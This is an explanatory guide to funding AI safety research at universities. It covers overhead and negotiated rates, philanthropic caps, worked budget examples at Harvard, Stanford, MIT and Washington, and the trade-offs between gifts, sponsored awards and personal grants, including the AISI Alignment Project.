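# AI safety grants and university funding rules: overhead, grant length, who is paid, and government programmes

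## How a university takes in outside money, and who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research is about preventing harm from advanced AI systems. It includes alignment, which is about making AI systems do what people intend. Some AI safety researchers work for AI companies or independent non-profits. Others hold university posts, in computer science but also in mathematics, philosophy, economics or law, and need outside money to pay for students, computing and sometimes their own time.

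Much of the money for AI safety research comes from private philanthropy, but universities designed their procedures for accepting money largely around government agencies. Those procedures determine who signs for a grant, who may spend it and how much of it goes towards buildings and administration. Philanthropic funders of AI safety have their own practices, and an academic who wants their money has to reconcile these with the university's procedures.

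### The path of a grant

The academic who leads a funded project and is responsible for it is called the principal investigator, but the grant usually goes to their institution. Jeremy Berg, who ran one of the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the main US funder of medical research) from 2003 to 2011, makes this point about US federal grants in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Indirect Costs*. Foundations that support university research mostly work the same way. The university signs an agreement, which administrators call a sponsored award, with a budget, reports and conditions. A central research office manages the award from proposal to final report.

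Suppose a computer scientist wants $300,000 from a foundation to study deception in language models. She writes a description of the work and drafts a budget. At the University of Texas at Austin, according to UT Austin's *Lifecycle of a Grant FAQ*, she would enter both in the university's software, along with a justification for each cost and the funder's guidelines, at least four business days before the funder's deadline. If a colleague at another university will do part of the work, she also needs that university's budget and an officially signed letter of commitment. At the University of California, San Francisco, office staff do more of the drafting. According to UCSF's *Project Life Cycle*, the investigator supplies the items and their prices, and the staff turn them into a budget that meets the funder's and the university's rules. The head of department then approves the proposal.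 Only certified office staff may submit it, because only they can commit the university.

After a federal programme officer recommends a grant, the award may take another four to eight weeks or longer, according to UT Austin. The university's research office then reads the terms. Federal terms are mostly fixed, but private ones normally need negotiation, which the office leads, typically over inventions, publication rights, liability and ownership of the results. This matters for AI safety because so much of the field's money is private. A small foundation with an unfamiliar agreement may take up more of the office's time than a much larger federal grant on standard terms.

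The investigator may discuss the science and the size of the budget with the funder, but not overhead. UT Austin tells its academics not to negotiate the overhead rate or hint that the university would accept a lower one. If a funder refuses to pay the full rate, the research office takes over the conversation. The rule exists because the university must pay for buildings and accountants whatever the funder decides, and its other income has to cover any part the funder doesn't pay.

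Once the two sides agree, an official with authority to bind the university signs, and the investigator signs a separate acknowledgement accepting the conditions. The office then opens an account for the project. At UT Austin, this usually happens within three to five days after the office processes the award notice. The investigator normally cannot spend anything until she has the account number, but the university may extend limited credit for emergencies if the funder confirms the award, and many federal agencies accept costs incurred up to 90 days before the start date.

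Spending also goes through the university. A new postdoc (a researcher on a fixed-term post after the doctorate) becomes a university employee, with the university's pay scale and benefits, and the purchasing department buys any new server. The office and the academic's own department monitor the account, keep records for auditors and send the funder its financial and technical reports. The University of Iowa's *The Life Cycle of a Sponsored Program* (2026), a set of training slides, opens with an investigator who has just won a grant but cannot yet spend the money or hire a team, a complaint that administrators evidently know.

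The university holds the grant, so an academic who changes jobs can't simply take it along. At UT Austin, the office has to close the account, which takes at least 30 days after the chosen end date, and work out how much money is left. The old university gives up the project, and the funder awards it again to the new one.

### Direct costs, indirect costs and the negotiated rate

A university grant budget has two parts, direct costs and indirect costs. Direct costs can be tied to a single project, such as a postdoc's salary, conference travel or computing time. Indirect costs, or overhead, are shared by many projects. They include heating, cleaning, libraries, wear on buildings, the research office and the committee that reviews experiments on human subjects. US regulations, published online in the eCFR, define indirect costs as those that benefit more than one project and cannot be divided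 up without disproportionate effort. American universities also call them facilities and administrative costs, or F&A.

Nobody works out how much heating one grant used. Since around the beginning of the 1960s, Berg explains, US universities have added up their indirect costs across the whole institution and divided the sum by their direct costs, with some items removed. The result is a percentage, which the university then applies to each grant:

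overhead = rate × the direct costs that count

Accountants call the direct costs on which overhead is charged "modified total direct costs". They comprise salaries, benefits, materials, supplies, services, travel and only the first $50,000 of each subaward (money that the university passes on to a partner institution). They exclude equipment, building works, rent, patient care, tuition and scholarships.

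The exclusions exist because overhead should roughly follow the use of buildings and staff, and some large payments use very little of either. Berg's example is equipment that goes into a laboratory the university already heats and cleans, and that brings no further administration. A large subaward is similar, since the partner houses the work and has its own overhead. If such items counted, a project that bought an expensive machine would pay a much larger share of the university's running costs than a similar project that didn't, without using much more of its buildings or staff time.

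Berg's worked example is a project with $300,000 of direct costs at a university with a 55 per cent overhead rate. The university charges no overhead on $90,000 of those costs, which are for equipment. Overhead is therefore 0.55 × $210,000, or $115,500, which is 27.8 per cent of the $415,500 grant. If the university had charged overhead on the equipment too, the charge would have been $165,000, or about 35 per cent of a larger total.

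Overhead on AI model research can differ a good deal depending on whether a project buys or rents its computers. The federal definition of equipment includes computer systems that have a useful life of more than a year and cost at least $10,000 each, or less if the university sets a lower threshold in its own accounts. A $40,000 server therefore counts as equipment and carries no overhead. Cloud computing is, on a plain reading, a service, so renting $40,000 of it adds $22,000 in overhead at a 55 per cent rate, unless the university has the government's approval to treat it differently.

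The percentage is the negotiated rate, which each US university agrees with the federal government. The university submits detailed records of its spending on facilities and administration and of how much research it carried out. Either the Department of Health and Human Services or the Office of Naval Research examines the records and agrees a rate, which then applies to every federal agency. UC Davis' *Understanding Indirect (Facilities and Administration) Costs and Addressing Common Myths* describes a review every three to four years. Berg adds that universities under the Office of Naval Research usually negotiate annually. Since 1992 the government has limited the administrative part of the rate to 26 per cent, and universities pay any administrative costs above that themselves.

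Among the 100 institutions with the most NIH money in fiscal year 2024, Berg found overhead rates from 43.0 to 96.9 per cent. The highest were at independent hospitals and research institutes, which the 26 per cent limit does not cover. Overhead as a share of all the money received was lower, from 21.8 to 37.0 per cent, with a median of 28.9. People often confuse the two figures, but a university with a rate of 55 per cent does not keep 55 cents of each dollar.

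Berg and UC Davis both say that even full payment leaves universities short of their real costs. Both speak from inside the system, and an audit showing that a university spent the money does not show that it could not have spent less. Either way, a lower rate from a foundation does not reduce the university's costs, and someone at the university must cover the difference between the overhead it requires and what the funder pays.

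NIH's *Reimbursement of Indirect Costs* confirms that negotiated rates remained in force for NIH awards under the 2026 appropriations act, though the rates are in political dispute. A White House proposal would not change the negotiations but, according to a summary by the university associations COGR, AAU and APLU (2026), would have agencies prefer applicants with lower rates when all else is equal. Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that the proposal cannot become final before mid-December.

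British universities use full economic costing, which means they calculate the entire cost of a project, including a share of their buildings, academics' time and central services. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder) usually pays 80 per cent of that cost. *Costs you can apply for*, UKRI's guidance for engineering and the physical sciences, requires the university to agree to find the rest. Research councils pay some costs in full, which UKRI's *Full economic costing fund headings* calls "exception costs".

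### Who pays for AI safety research

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety research. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its head of AI safety grant-making puts its funding for technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

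The table's figures for funders other than Coefficient Giving are rougher. They come from the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose numbers are often best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
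| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |

The estimates for 2026 are somewhat doubtful. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, the compilers doubled the amount it moved in the first half of the year, when it was moving money quickly. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in the company OpenAI, includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people in the same programme as the safety of AI models. Some money is also counted twice, when one funder gives to another. Even so, funding is clearly growing, and totals from 2024 or earlier are out of date.

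Not all of this money goes to universities. Coefficient Giving's largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. It also recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a research laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. None of the three is a university. These are also commitments, some of which the recipients will spend over several years, so the $1 billion for 2026 will not all be spent on research that year.

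These funders are also unusually fast. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The money is to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. At a university, the research office begins work on the agreement at roughly the point when the funder approves the grant.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, suits universities better than most funders do because it concentrates on academic research. Its 27 AI safety grants in 2025 averaged about $370,000, close to the size of Berg's example and enough to pay for a small team for a year or two.

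Smaller regranting funds collect money from donors and pass it on in modest sums. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. It gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who decide independently, and a grant can go through in days. The Long-Term Future Fund gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, or about $3 million a year by the bulletin's estimate, but the fund is in transition and payments may be late. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making fast grants in 2026 and expects to give about $4 million. Together, the three amount to little more than one per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit, but they matter more than that share suggests to a student who needs three months' support.

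AI companies often give researchers computing instead of cash. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (October 2026) reported that the chipmaker had promised British researchers access to its machines worth $50 million a year for five years, with support for an Oxford-led laboratory and a project under University College London and Imperial College London. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service to people who study the safety of models with openly available weights. Computing is a large cost in this field, so these contributions help, but they cannot cover a postdoc's salary.

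Governments pay for a great deal of academic science but play a small part in funding AI safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million in total, not per year, some of it from companies and charities. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems offered about $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024, partly paid for by Open Philanthropy, but that figure is no longer current.

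Funding for AI safety research meets four difficulties at universities. Many philanthropic funders cap overhead, some at ten per cent, while a university's negotiated rate may be above fifty. Grants are also short. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, which is less time than a doctorate takes. Some funders prefer to pay individuals, but university research offices are set up to receive money for the institution. Finally, there are few government programmes for AI safety, although government grants are the kind that university offices know best how to handle.

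## Budgeting a grant when the funder caps overhead

Most funders of AI safety research cap overhead at about 10 per cent. When a university requires more, the investigator has to calculate the shortfall, which MIT calls "under-recovery", and find someone to pay it, usually before the university will submit the proposal.

### What the funders pay

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to overhead of 10 per cent of total direct costs. In the funder's example, a grant of $110 can include $10 of overhead, because the other $100 is direct costs. A grant of $100 with $10 of overhead breaks the rule, because $10 is about 11 per cent of the remaining $90. A university can therefore claim at most one eleventh of the total grant in overhead, or $90,909 of a $1 million grant.

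Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* has the same percentage but applies it to the whole award, so that a $1 million award can include $100,000 of overhead. That leaves $900,000 of direct costs, and the overhead is 11.1 per cent of them. The same budget would exceed Coefficient Giving's limit by $9,091. An investigator who applies to both funders needs two budgets:

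Coefficient Giving: overhead ≤ direct costs ÷ 10, or total ÷ 11

Schmidt Sciences: overhead ≤ direct costs ÷ 9, or total ÷ 10

Other AI safety funders have similar limits. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems and people, allowed 10 per cent of direct costs for overhead in its *Research Grants 2025*. OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* has the same limit for colleges and universities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, set a higher limit of 15 per cent in its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), and a fundsforNGOs listing of its 2024 call gives the same figure. The institute did not specify whether the 15 per cent applied to direct costs or to the whole grant, so the table gives both results.

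| Funder | Limit on overhead | Most it pays on $500,000 of direct costs |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 10% of direct costs | $50,000 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 10% of direct costs | $50,000 |
| OpenAI | 10% of direct costs | $50,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10% of the whole award | $55,556 |
| Future of Life Institute | 15%, base not specified | $75,000 or $88,235 |

Comparing Coefficient Giving's 10 per cent with a negotiated rate of 55 per cent slightly exaggerates the gap, because Coefficient Giving pays overhead on all direct costs, including the equipment and tuition that the negotiated rate leaves out. On Berg's example project, it would pay up to $30,000 in overhead, or 14.3 per cent of the $210,000 that counts under federal rules. Even at that maximum, the university would be $85,500 short of its full overhead.

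Coefficient Giving doesn't let the lead university charge overhead on money it transfers to subgrantees or subcontractors, whereas federal rules allow overhead on the first $50,000 of each subaward. Coefficient Giving's rule is fairly new, since the April 2024 copy of Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* has the same cap and examples but doesn't mention subgrants. If $150,000 of a $500,000 budget goes to another university, the lead university can now claim $35,000 of overhead, down from $50,000 under the old wording.

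Another funder, whose policy FORCE11 has published, justifies such a rule on the usual grounds that money passed directly to a third party often creates few indirect costs for the main grantee. That is reasonable for a large payment to one partner but less so for small payments to five, since the lead university has to write an agreement with each partner and check its invoices and reports.

### A $500,000 project at Harvard

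Harvard's *FAS and SEAS Policy on Assessments and Indirect Costs* sets out in detail what an investigator must do when an overhead cap leaves a shortfall. It covers the Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS) and the engineering school (SEAS), where Harvard's computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and economists mostly work. The policy took effect on 1 November 2025 as a pilot, so the terms may change.

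Under Harvard's policy, a foundation or other non-profit must pay overhead of at least 15 per cent on every budget item except capital equipment. If the funder offers more than 15 per cent, Harvard takes the higher rate. If the funder caps overhead below 15 per cent, Harvard will accept the money only if the investigator makes up the difference in one of a few permitted ways.

On a project with $500,000 of direct costs, all for salaries, travel and rented computing, Coefficient Giving pays $50,000 of overhead. Harvard requires at least $75,000, which leaves a gap of $25,000. Harvard itself gives up much more by accepting its minimum. At 68.5 per cent, the rate it expects from companies, overhead would be $342,500, which is $267,500 above that minimum.

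The size of the shortfall depends on the contents of the budget and on who the sponsor is:

| $500,000 of direct costs | Funder pays | Harvard's minimum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, travel and rented computing | $50,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| The same total, with $100,000 for servers | $50,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| The same total, with $100,000 for a partner university | $40,000 | $75,000 | $35,000 |
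| No servers or partner, but a company as sponsor | $50,000 | $342,500 | $292,500 |

Buying servers reduces the shortfall because Harvard leaves capital equipment out when calculating its minimum overhead, while Coefficient Giving includes it in the direct costs on which it pays 10 per cent. The shortfall disappears if a third of the budget is equipment and Harvard claims the full overhead the funder allows. If Harvard claimed overhead only on the other $400,000, the shortfall in the second row would be $20,000. Renting computing does not reduce the shortfall in this way, so a project that could use either should compare the two before the budget is final.

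A partner university has the opposite effect. On a plain reading, Harvard's minimum also applies to the partner's $100,000, but Coefficient Giving pays no overhead on it.

The last row is the most serious case. Harvard expects companies and foreign governments, which would include the UK's AISI, to pay overhead of at least 68.5 per cent on research, calculated on the federal base. The rate is 34 per cent for other sponsored activities, such as a conference, and 26 per cent for research off campus. If a company publishes a lower maximum, the investigator has to make up the entire difference. A professor who tried to do this by adding her own salary to the budget would need about $705,000 of it on top of the $500,000 for the research, because the salary would also incur overhead.

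A 10 per cent overhead offer from a company leaves a shortfall almost twelve times as large as the same offer from a foundation, so an applicant to OpenAI needs to know which legal entity would sign the agreement.

### Ways of making up the shortfall

A professor's most practical remedy is usually to charge part of her salary to the grant. Harvard normally pays professors' academic-year salaries from central sources such as its endowment. If the grant pays $25,000 of salary and benefits, Harvard saves $25,000 of central money, which replaces the missing overhead. For a professor who costs $250,000 a year, $25,000 covers 5 per cent of her time for two years.

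If the funder will not go above $550,000, the $25,000 salary charge leaves $475,000 for students, postdocs and computing. If the funder agrees to a larger grant, the investigator can add the salary on top, but this raises the dollar amounts of both the 15 per cent minimum and the 10 per cent that the funder pays. The salary charge therefore has to be $26,316, and the grant grows from $550,000 to $578,947. The funder then pays almost $79,000 beyond the original research costs, compared with the $50,000 that a 10 per cent cap suggests, though it gets some of a professor's time in return.

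Only faculty whose salaries come from central funds can use this remedy. A research scientist already paid from grants has no central salary for a new grant to replace. The funder also has to allow it. Schmidt Sciences accepts staff salaries in budgets, and the Cooperative AI Foundation pays research staff but does not fund teaching. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute offered summer salary and money to release academics from teaching. Summer salary would not help at Harvard, which specifies pay for the academic year.

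The investigator can also charge the grant for costs that Harvard would normally pay centrally. Harvard's examples include administrative salaries, office supplies, printing, rent and renovation. The costs must support the project, and the funder must permit them. This suits a research group with its own coordinator or rented office better than a professor with two students, who would struggle to find $25,000 of such costs.

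A funder may regard these charges as overhead under another name. Coefficient Giving defines indirect costs as general operating and administrative expenses that the grantee has not allocated to, or identified with, a specific project. An administrator who spends one day a week on the project could reasonably count as a direct cost, but a share of the dean's office could not. The MacArthur Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy* explicitly counts a project's share of rent and utilities as project costs, and the foundation pays 29 per cent on top for central administration. AI safety funders give less detail, so an investigator who wants to charge rent should get the funder's agreement in writing.

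Using discretionary money is simpler. The investigator pays the $25,000 from unrestricted funds she controls, such as money that came with her appointment, and the funder's budget doesn't change. Senior professors are the most likely to have such funds. A new assistant professor may have some, but she will probably need them to hire her first students, and few postdocs have any.

The last option is a waiver, in which Harvard gives up the missing overhead. Harvard says waivers are rare and meant for investigators who cannot use any of the other methods, so they are mainly for people with neither a centrally paid salary nor discretionary money. In either school, research administration reviews the request. In the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the Dean's Office must also approve waivers of more than $50,000. With a 10 per cent cap and no exempt items, a project reaches that threshold at $1 million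 of direct costs.

A gift does not avoid the problem, as Harvard also takes at least 15 per cent of most spending from gifts.

### Grants that Harvard exempts

For some awards, Harvard accepts whatever rate the funder has published, and nobody has to make up a shortfall. One category is student support, which covers fellowships and stipends paid through the university. A dissertation grant led by the student can qualify, but a grant led by a professor can't, even if most of the money goes to students' salaries and tuition. This matters in AI safety because many professors want money to pay doctoral students. If a funder gives a student a fellowship directly, the professor pays no overhead, although the student has to win the award. Even for exempt awards, the office asks for a calculation of the shortfall and a signature approving the exemption.

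Postdoctoral and sabbatical fellowships are also exempt, and so are grants for construction, equipment or instruments.

An award counts as early-career only if the funder's guidelines state that it is specifically for early-career investigators, the professor received her doctorate within the past ten years, and she does not have tenure when she applies. An assistant professor who wins an ordinary grant does not qualify just because she is junior. Schmidt Sciences, for example, lets junior faculty apply to its general programme, but this does not make the programme an early-career award.

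It is harder to tell whether the Cooperative AI Foundation's early-career track counts as an early-career award at Harvard, which defines such awards as support for early-stage faculty. In 2025 the track offered up to £100,000 for projects of up to 12 months, mostly to people within two or three years of their doctorate. The foundation's examples of eligible people are postdocs, doctoral students and junior independent researchers, so a new assistant professor would have to ask the research office. Only about £4,500 is at stake on the largest grant, and charging it as salary might be quicker than settling the question.

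### The same grant elsewhere

The investigator with a $500,000 project would have no shortfall to make up at the University of Washington. The university's *Non-Profit Sponsor Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* commits it to accepting a non-profit's overhead policy if the sponsor has published it on its website, in the programme announcement or on its application forms. Coefficient Giving's policy qualifies because it is published online. Washington covers the whole shortfall itself, whereas Harvard covers most of it and asks the investigator to contribute.

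The University of Washington also lists the overhead rates of sponsors it deals with. In the December 2025 version of the list, *Foundation Indirect Cost Policies*, the Ford Foundation pays 10 per cent, the Gates, Hewlett and Sloan foundations pay 15 per cent, and dozens of funders pay no overhead. Only a few pay more than 20 per cent. Universities therefore have plenty of experience with caps like Coefficient Giving's.

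Stanford's *Rates* (2021), a page the university updates, gives a negotiated rate of 54 per cent for on-campus research in fiscal year 2026. If the rate applies to all of a grant's $500,000 in direct costs, overhead comes to $270,000, so accepting $50,000 costs the university $220,000. According to *Indirect (F&A) Cost Waivers*, Stanford may accept a funder's limit if the funder has a written public policy that it applies consistently, or if a public call for proposals sets the limit. Stanford lists the funders it has already approved, and an investigator whose funder is missing can send the university a link to the policy.

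A cap on overhead can still cost a Stanford investigator money. According to Stanford's *Budgets and Budget Justifications*, a grant outside the medical school normally pays 45 per cent of a research assistant's tuition allowance and the university pays the rest, but the grant's share rises to 60 per cent if the funder does not pay full overhead. That is an extra $1,500 for every $10,000 of tuition, which can add up to a substantial part of the budget over several students and years.

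Stanford also collects an "infrastructure charge" on restricted money from non-federal sponsors, even when it waives overhead. The most recent rate it lists is 8 per cent, or $40,000 on $500,000 of spending. A funder might reasonably regard the charge as overhead, which would bring the total to 18 per cent of direct costs. Stanford has exemptions, so the investigator should ask whether one applies before she finishes the budget.

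MIT does not waive overhead for anyone. Under MIT's *Under-recovery of F&A Costs*, the investigator's department, laboratory or centre pays the shortfall from its own money and a central MIT allocation. The investigator has to request this money before submitting a proposal, and the head of department reviews the request. MIT intends the central allocation for faculty, although deans can make exceptions. A research scientist who leads her own AI safety project may therefore find it harder to accept a capped grant than a professor would. In its *Sponsor-Specific Under-recovery Guidance*, MIT commits to paying the whole shortfall for a few postdoctoral awards from NIH and the Simons Foundation. None of the AI safety funders has such an arrangement at MIT.

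All four universities are much stricter with companies. MIT does not allow a shortfall on company awards, though an investigator can take a particular case to the Vice President for Research. Stanford does not consider waivers for companies, and neither does Washington, according to the University of Washington's *F&A Waiver Request*. Stanford considers requests involving a company's charitable foundation case by case. Harvard is the most flexible in one respect, because it lets the investigator pay the difference, but the amount is usually too large for her to cover.

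### Why it helps when a funder publishes its cap

If a funder writes privately to a professor to offer 10 per cent overhead, she has to request an exception, and someone senior has to decide whether her project deserves one. Stanford grants these exceptions only in very limited circumstances. It considers, among other things, whether a waiver would be fair to colleagues whose grants pay full overhead and whether the funder could afford to pay more.

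If the funder has published an overhead limit for all universities, the research office only needs to check that the limit exists. At the University of British Columbia, the office can verify the rate from the sponsor's website or from an application form that sets one rate for all applicants. At the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, investigators who budget the maximum in a funder's written policy do not need the *Facilities and Administrative Cost Waiver / Reduction Form*, which took effect in January 2026. The form is for investigators who want to charge less than the funder allows.

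Universities treat a private discount on overhead differently from a funder's uniform public limit because other sponsors could ask for the same discount. The public limit is not negotiable, so the university can only accept it or lose the grant. *Facilities and Administrative Rate Reduction and Waiver*, from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS), describes the choice this way and notes that the campus is trying to increase its grant applications.

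The FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other causes, opened and closed in 2022. That year, in reply to a question from applicants, it announced that it would copy Open Philanthropy's cap on overhead. Both caps applied only to colleges and universities, and some applicants wondered why other non-profits were exempt. The most likely explanation is that a funder can discuss overhead with a small non-profit and decide whether the amount is reasonable, whereas a university charges its standard rate unless the funder has a published cap. Open Philanthropy's policy doesn't include a reason, so this is an inference from how universities behave.

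This works only if the funder keeps to its own limit. Stanford reserves the right to charge a higher rate on future projects if it learns that the funder has paid more to someone else. A funder that gives one university 20 per cent may therefore lose its 10 per cent rate at Stanford.

Some universities also set conditions for accepting a funder's overhead limit. Georgia Tech (2014) accepts an American charity's limit if it is in the call for proposals and applies to all grantees. Under that wording, a general policy elsewhere on the funder's site might not be enough, and a foreign charity's limit would not be covered.

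A published cap helps less at Harvard and MIT. It establishes how much the funder will pay, but a Harvard investigator still has to find the remaining 5 per cent, and an MIT investigator still needs her department's approval.

### Mistakes that delay approval

Most of the errors that hold up a capped budget are easy to avoid if the investigator talks to the research office early:

- Calculating 10 per cent of the wrong total. A budget with $100,000 of overhead in a $1 million grant is correct for Schmidt Sciences and $9,091 too high for Coefficient Giving.
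- Reusing an old Open Philanthropy budget, which may include overhead on money for partners.
- Using the rate of a similarly named funder. The University of Washington lists Schmidt Futures at zero and has no entry for Schmidt Sciences, which pays 10 per cent.
- Cutting overhead below the funder's limit to make a proposal look cheaper. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Facilities & Administrative Costs* rules out voluntary reductions when a funder would pay the full rate, and at Lafayette the investigator would need a special form.
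- Promising the funder that the university will accept the cap. OpenAI asks applicants to confirm this with their institution before they apply.
- Leaving out proof of the cap. Alaska Fairbanks requires a copy of the funder's published policy with the proposal. New funders cause extra work, and one applicant at UC Berkeley had to ask the FTX Future Fund for its address, full name and charitable status because the research administrators needed them.
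- Asking for an exception too late. The University of California grants exceptions only before a proposal goes in, and UC Santa Cruz's *Exceptions to standard indirect cost recovery* sets a deadline of at least two weeks before submission for some requests. The office there won't send the budget until the approvals arrive. An investigator who starts four business days ahead, which is enough for an ordinary proposal at UT Austin, would miss the funder's deadline.
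- Moving shared costs into the direct budget without checking that they belong there. Stanford does not grant waivers to fix costs that an investigator has put in the wrong category, so she may have to rewrite the budget.

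## Choosing between a gift, a sponsored award and a personal grant

Money for AI safety research can reach an academic as a sponsored award, a gift or a personal grant. Sponsored awards and gifts both go to the university, but gifts have few or no conditions and fall under separate rules. A personal grant goes directly to the researcher.

Academics can rarely choose freely between the three forms, because the funder decides what it offers and the university decides whether a payment with conditions can count as a gift. They can still choose which funders to approach and ask about the form of funding before anyone drafts an agreement.

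The table compares one programme of each kind: OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants (which took applications until early 2024), the Alignment Project led by AISI, and Coefficient Giving's funding for career development and transition. The speeds are the funders' own targets.

| | Gift (OpenAI's Fast Grants) | Sponsored award (Alignment Project) | Personal grant (Coefficient Giving) |
|---|---|---|---|
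| Who signs | The university | The university | The researcher |
| Overhead | Funder pays up to 10%; Harvard charges 15% | Shared costs that support the project | None |
| Speed | Payment within a month of preliminary approval | Decision 8 to 10 weeks after the first deadline, then monthly payment in arrears | Decision in about six weeks |
| Reporting | Short email each quarter, write-up at the end | Monthly calls, milestones, final report | Notice of new income or a change of plan |
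| Results | Researcher publishes them | University owns them and the funder gets a licence | Depends on whether the researcher has an employer |
| Salary and benefits | Through the university | Through the university | Researcher arranges her own |
| If the researcher moves | University may keep the money | Agreement ends | Grant normally stays with her |

### Gifts

OpenAI launched the Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023 with $10 million for research on keeping AI systems safe once they become more capable than people. It offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline, which Northwestern University listed as 18 February 2024, and aimed to transfer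 the money within a month of preliminary approval. A professor who applied on the last day could have had the money by mid-April if OpenAI met both targets.

In return, OpenAI wanted a brief email every quarter, publication of the results, and a final write-up, which could simply be the papers. It had a standard grant agreement but was willing to work out a different one with a university, and it expected most university money to count as a gift. This saves time because the research office has much less to negotiate when a donor wants no rights over the results.

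The university has to agree that the money is a gift. Research offices usually look at what the funder gets in return, and they treat deliverables, detailed budgets and a right to stop payment as signs of a sponsored award. OpenAI asked applicants for yearly budgets and a timeline of milestones, and it sometimes planned to pay multi-year grants annually after a light review. A research office could reasonably object to the review. A professor who wants a gift would do better to ask for a single payment and keep the milestones out of the agreement.

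A gift saves less overhead than many academics expect. Harvard calculates its 15 per cent charge on what a professor spends from a gift, so $100,000 with no student support in it divides like this:

research spending = $100,000 ÷ 1.15 = $86,957

charge = $100,000 − $86,957 = $13,043

A foundation award with a 10 per cent cap comes out almost the same. It has $90,909 of direct costs, and the professor can make up Harvard's shortfall by charging $4,545 of her own salary to the grant, which leaves $86,364 for research. The difference between the two forms is much larger for some kinds of spending, and when the money comes from a company:

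| What $100,000 pays for at Harvard | Left for research from a gift | Left for research from a sponsored award |
|---|---|---|
| A postdoc, foundation money | $86,957 | $86,364 |
| Direct student support, foundation money | $100,000 | $86,364 |
| Servers, foundation money | $86,957 | $100,000 |
| A postdoc, company money | $86,957 | $37,727 |

These figures assume that the donor accepts Harvard's charge on gifts, that sponsors cap overhead at 10 per cent, that the professor covers any shortfall with her salary, and that Harvard claims no overhead on servers. Harvard's charge on gifts applies to capital equipment but not student support, while its minimum overhead on a professor's foundation award applies to student pay but not equipment. A gift is therefore better for a professor who mainly wants to support doctoral students, and a sponsored award is better for one who mainly wants to buy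 equipment.

Company money makes the largest difference because Harvard's 68.5 per cent rate for companies covers their research awards but not their gifts.

Harvard does not normally accept a gift that prohibits its charge on gifts. If OpenAI had applied its 10 per cent cap to that charge, the professor would have had to cover the other 5 per cent from her salary or her discretionary money. A waiver is also harder to get for a gift than for a foundation award, because the dean needs approval from a university-wide committee.

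The Fast Grants were a single round. According to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, OpenAI ran the programme and at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. OpenAI later closed the Superalignment team, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, according to a summary of news coverage on Longterm Wiki. OpenAI now funds some outside alignment research through the Alignment Project, to which it has contributed £5.6 million, according to UK AISI. Academics who receive this money have to accept the terms of a sponsored award.

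### Sponsored awards

The Alignment Project makes grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and sometimes more, to researchers in any country. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the agreement is between the funders and the university or other organisation hosting the project, and that the researcher is not a party to it. The funders pay only the host, which passes money on to any collaborators and bears the risk if they fail to deliver.

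The terms are typically not negotiable, which shortens the process if the university can accept them. If it can't, the grant can't go ahead, so the research office should read the agreement before the investigator spends weeks on a proposal. AISI encourages applicants to contact the office early but lets them submit the first form, an expression of interest, before they have all their approvals. The agreement can be long. For example, the UK government's *Grant Funding Agreement* (2025), a general template for public grants, has separate clauses on audit, fraud, conflicts of interest, data protection, procurement, subsidies, environmental requirements and assets, among others. The Alignment Project's agreement has the same name, but the details may differ.

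AISI pays monthly in arrears, and each payment depends on reports against milestones. If a project spends £50,000 a month, the university pays the first £50,000 from its own funds, and probably the second as well if the claim takes a few weeks to process. A large university can manage this easily, but a small non-profit with two months' reserves may not be able to. AISI will consider one payment in advance in such cases.

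Unlike UKRI, the Alignment Project does not ask the university to pay a share of eligible costs, but it limits which costs are eligible. Staff costs need a full audit trail, so researchers have to record their time. Indirect costs such as rent, administrative support and shared computing qualify only if they directly support the project. Training does not qualify, nor does equipment mainly for use after the project ends. A university that wants to claim its usual overhead may have to justify the calculation.

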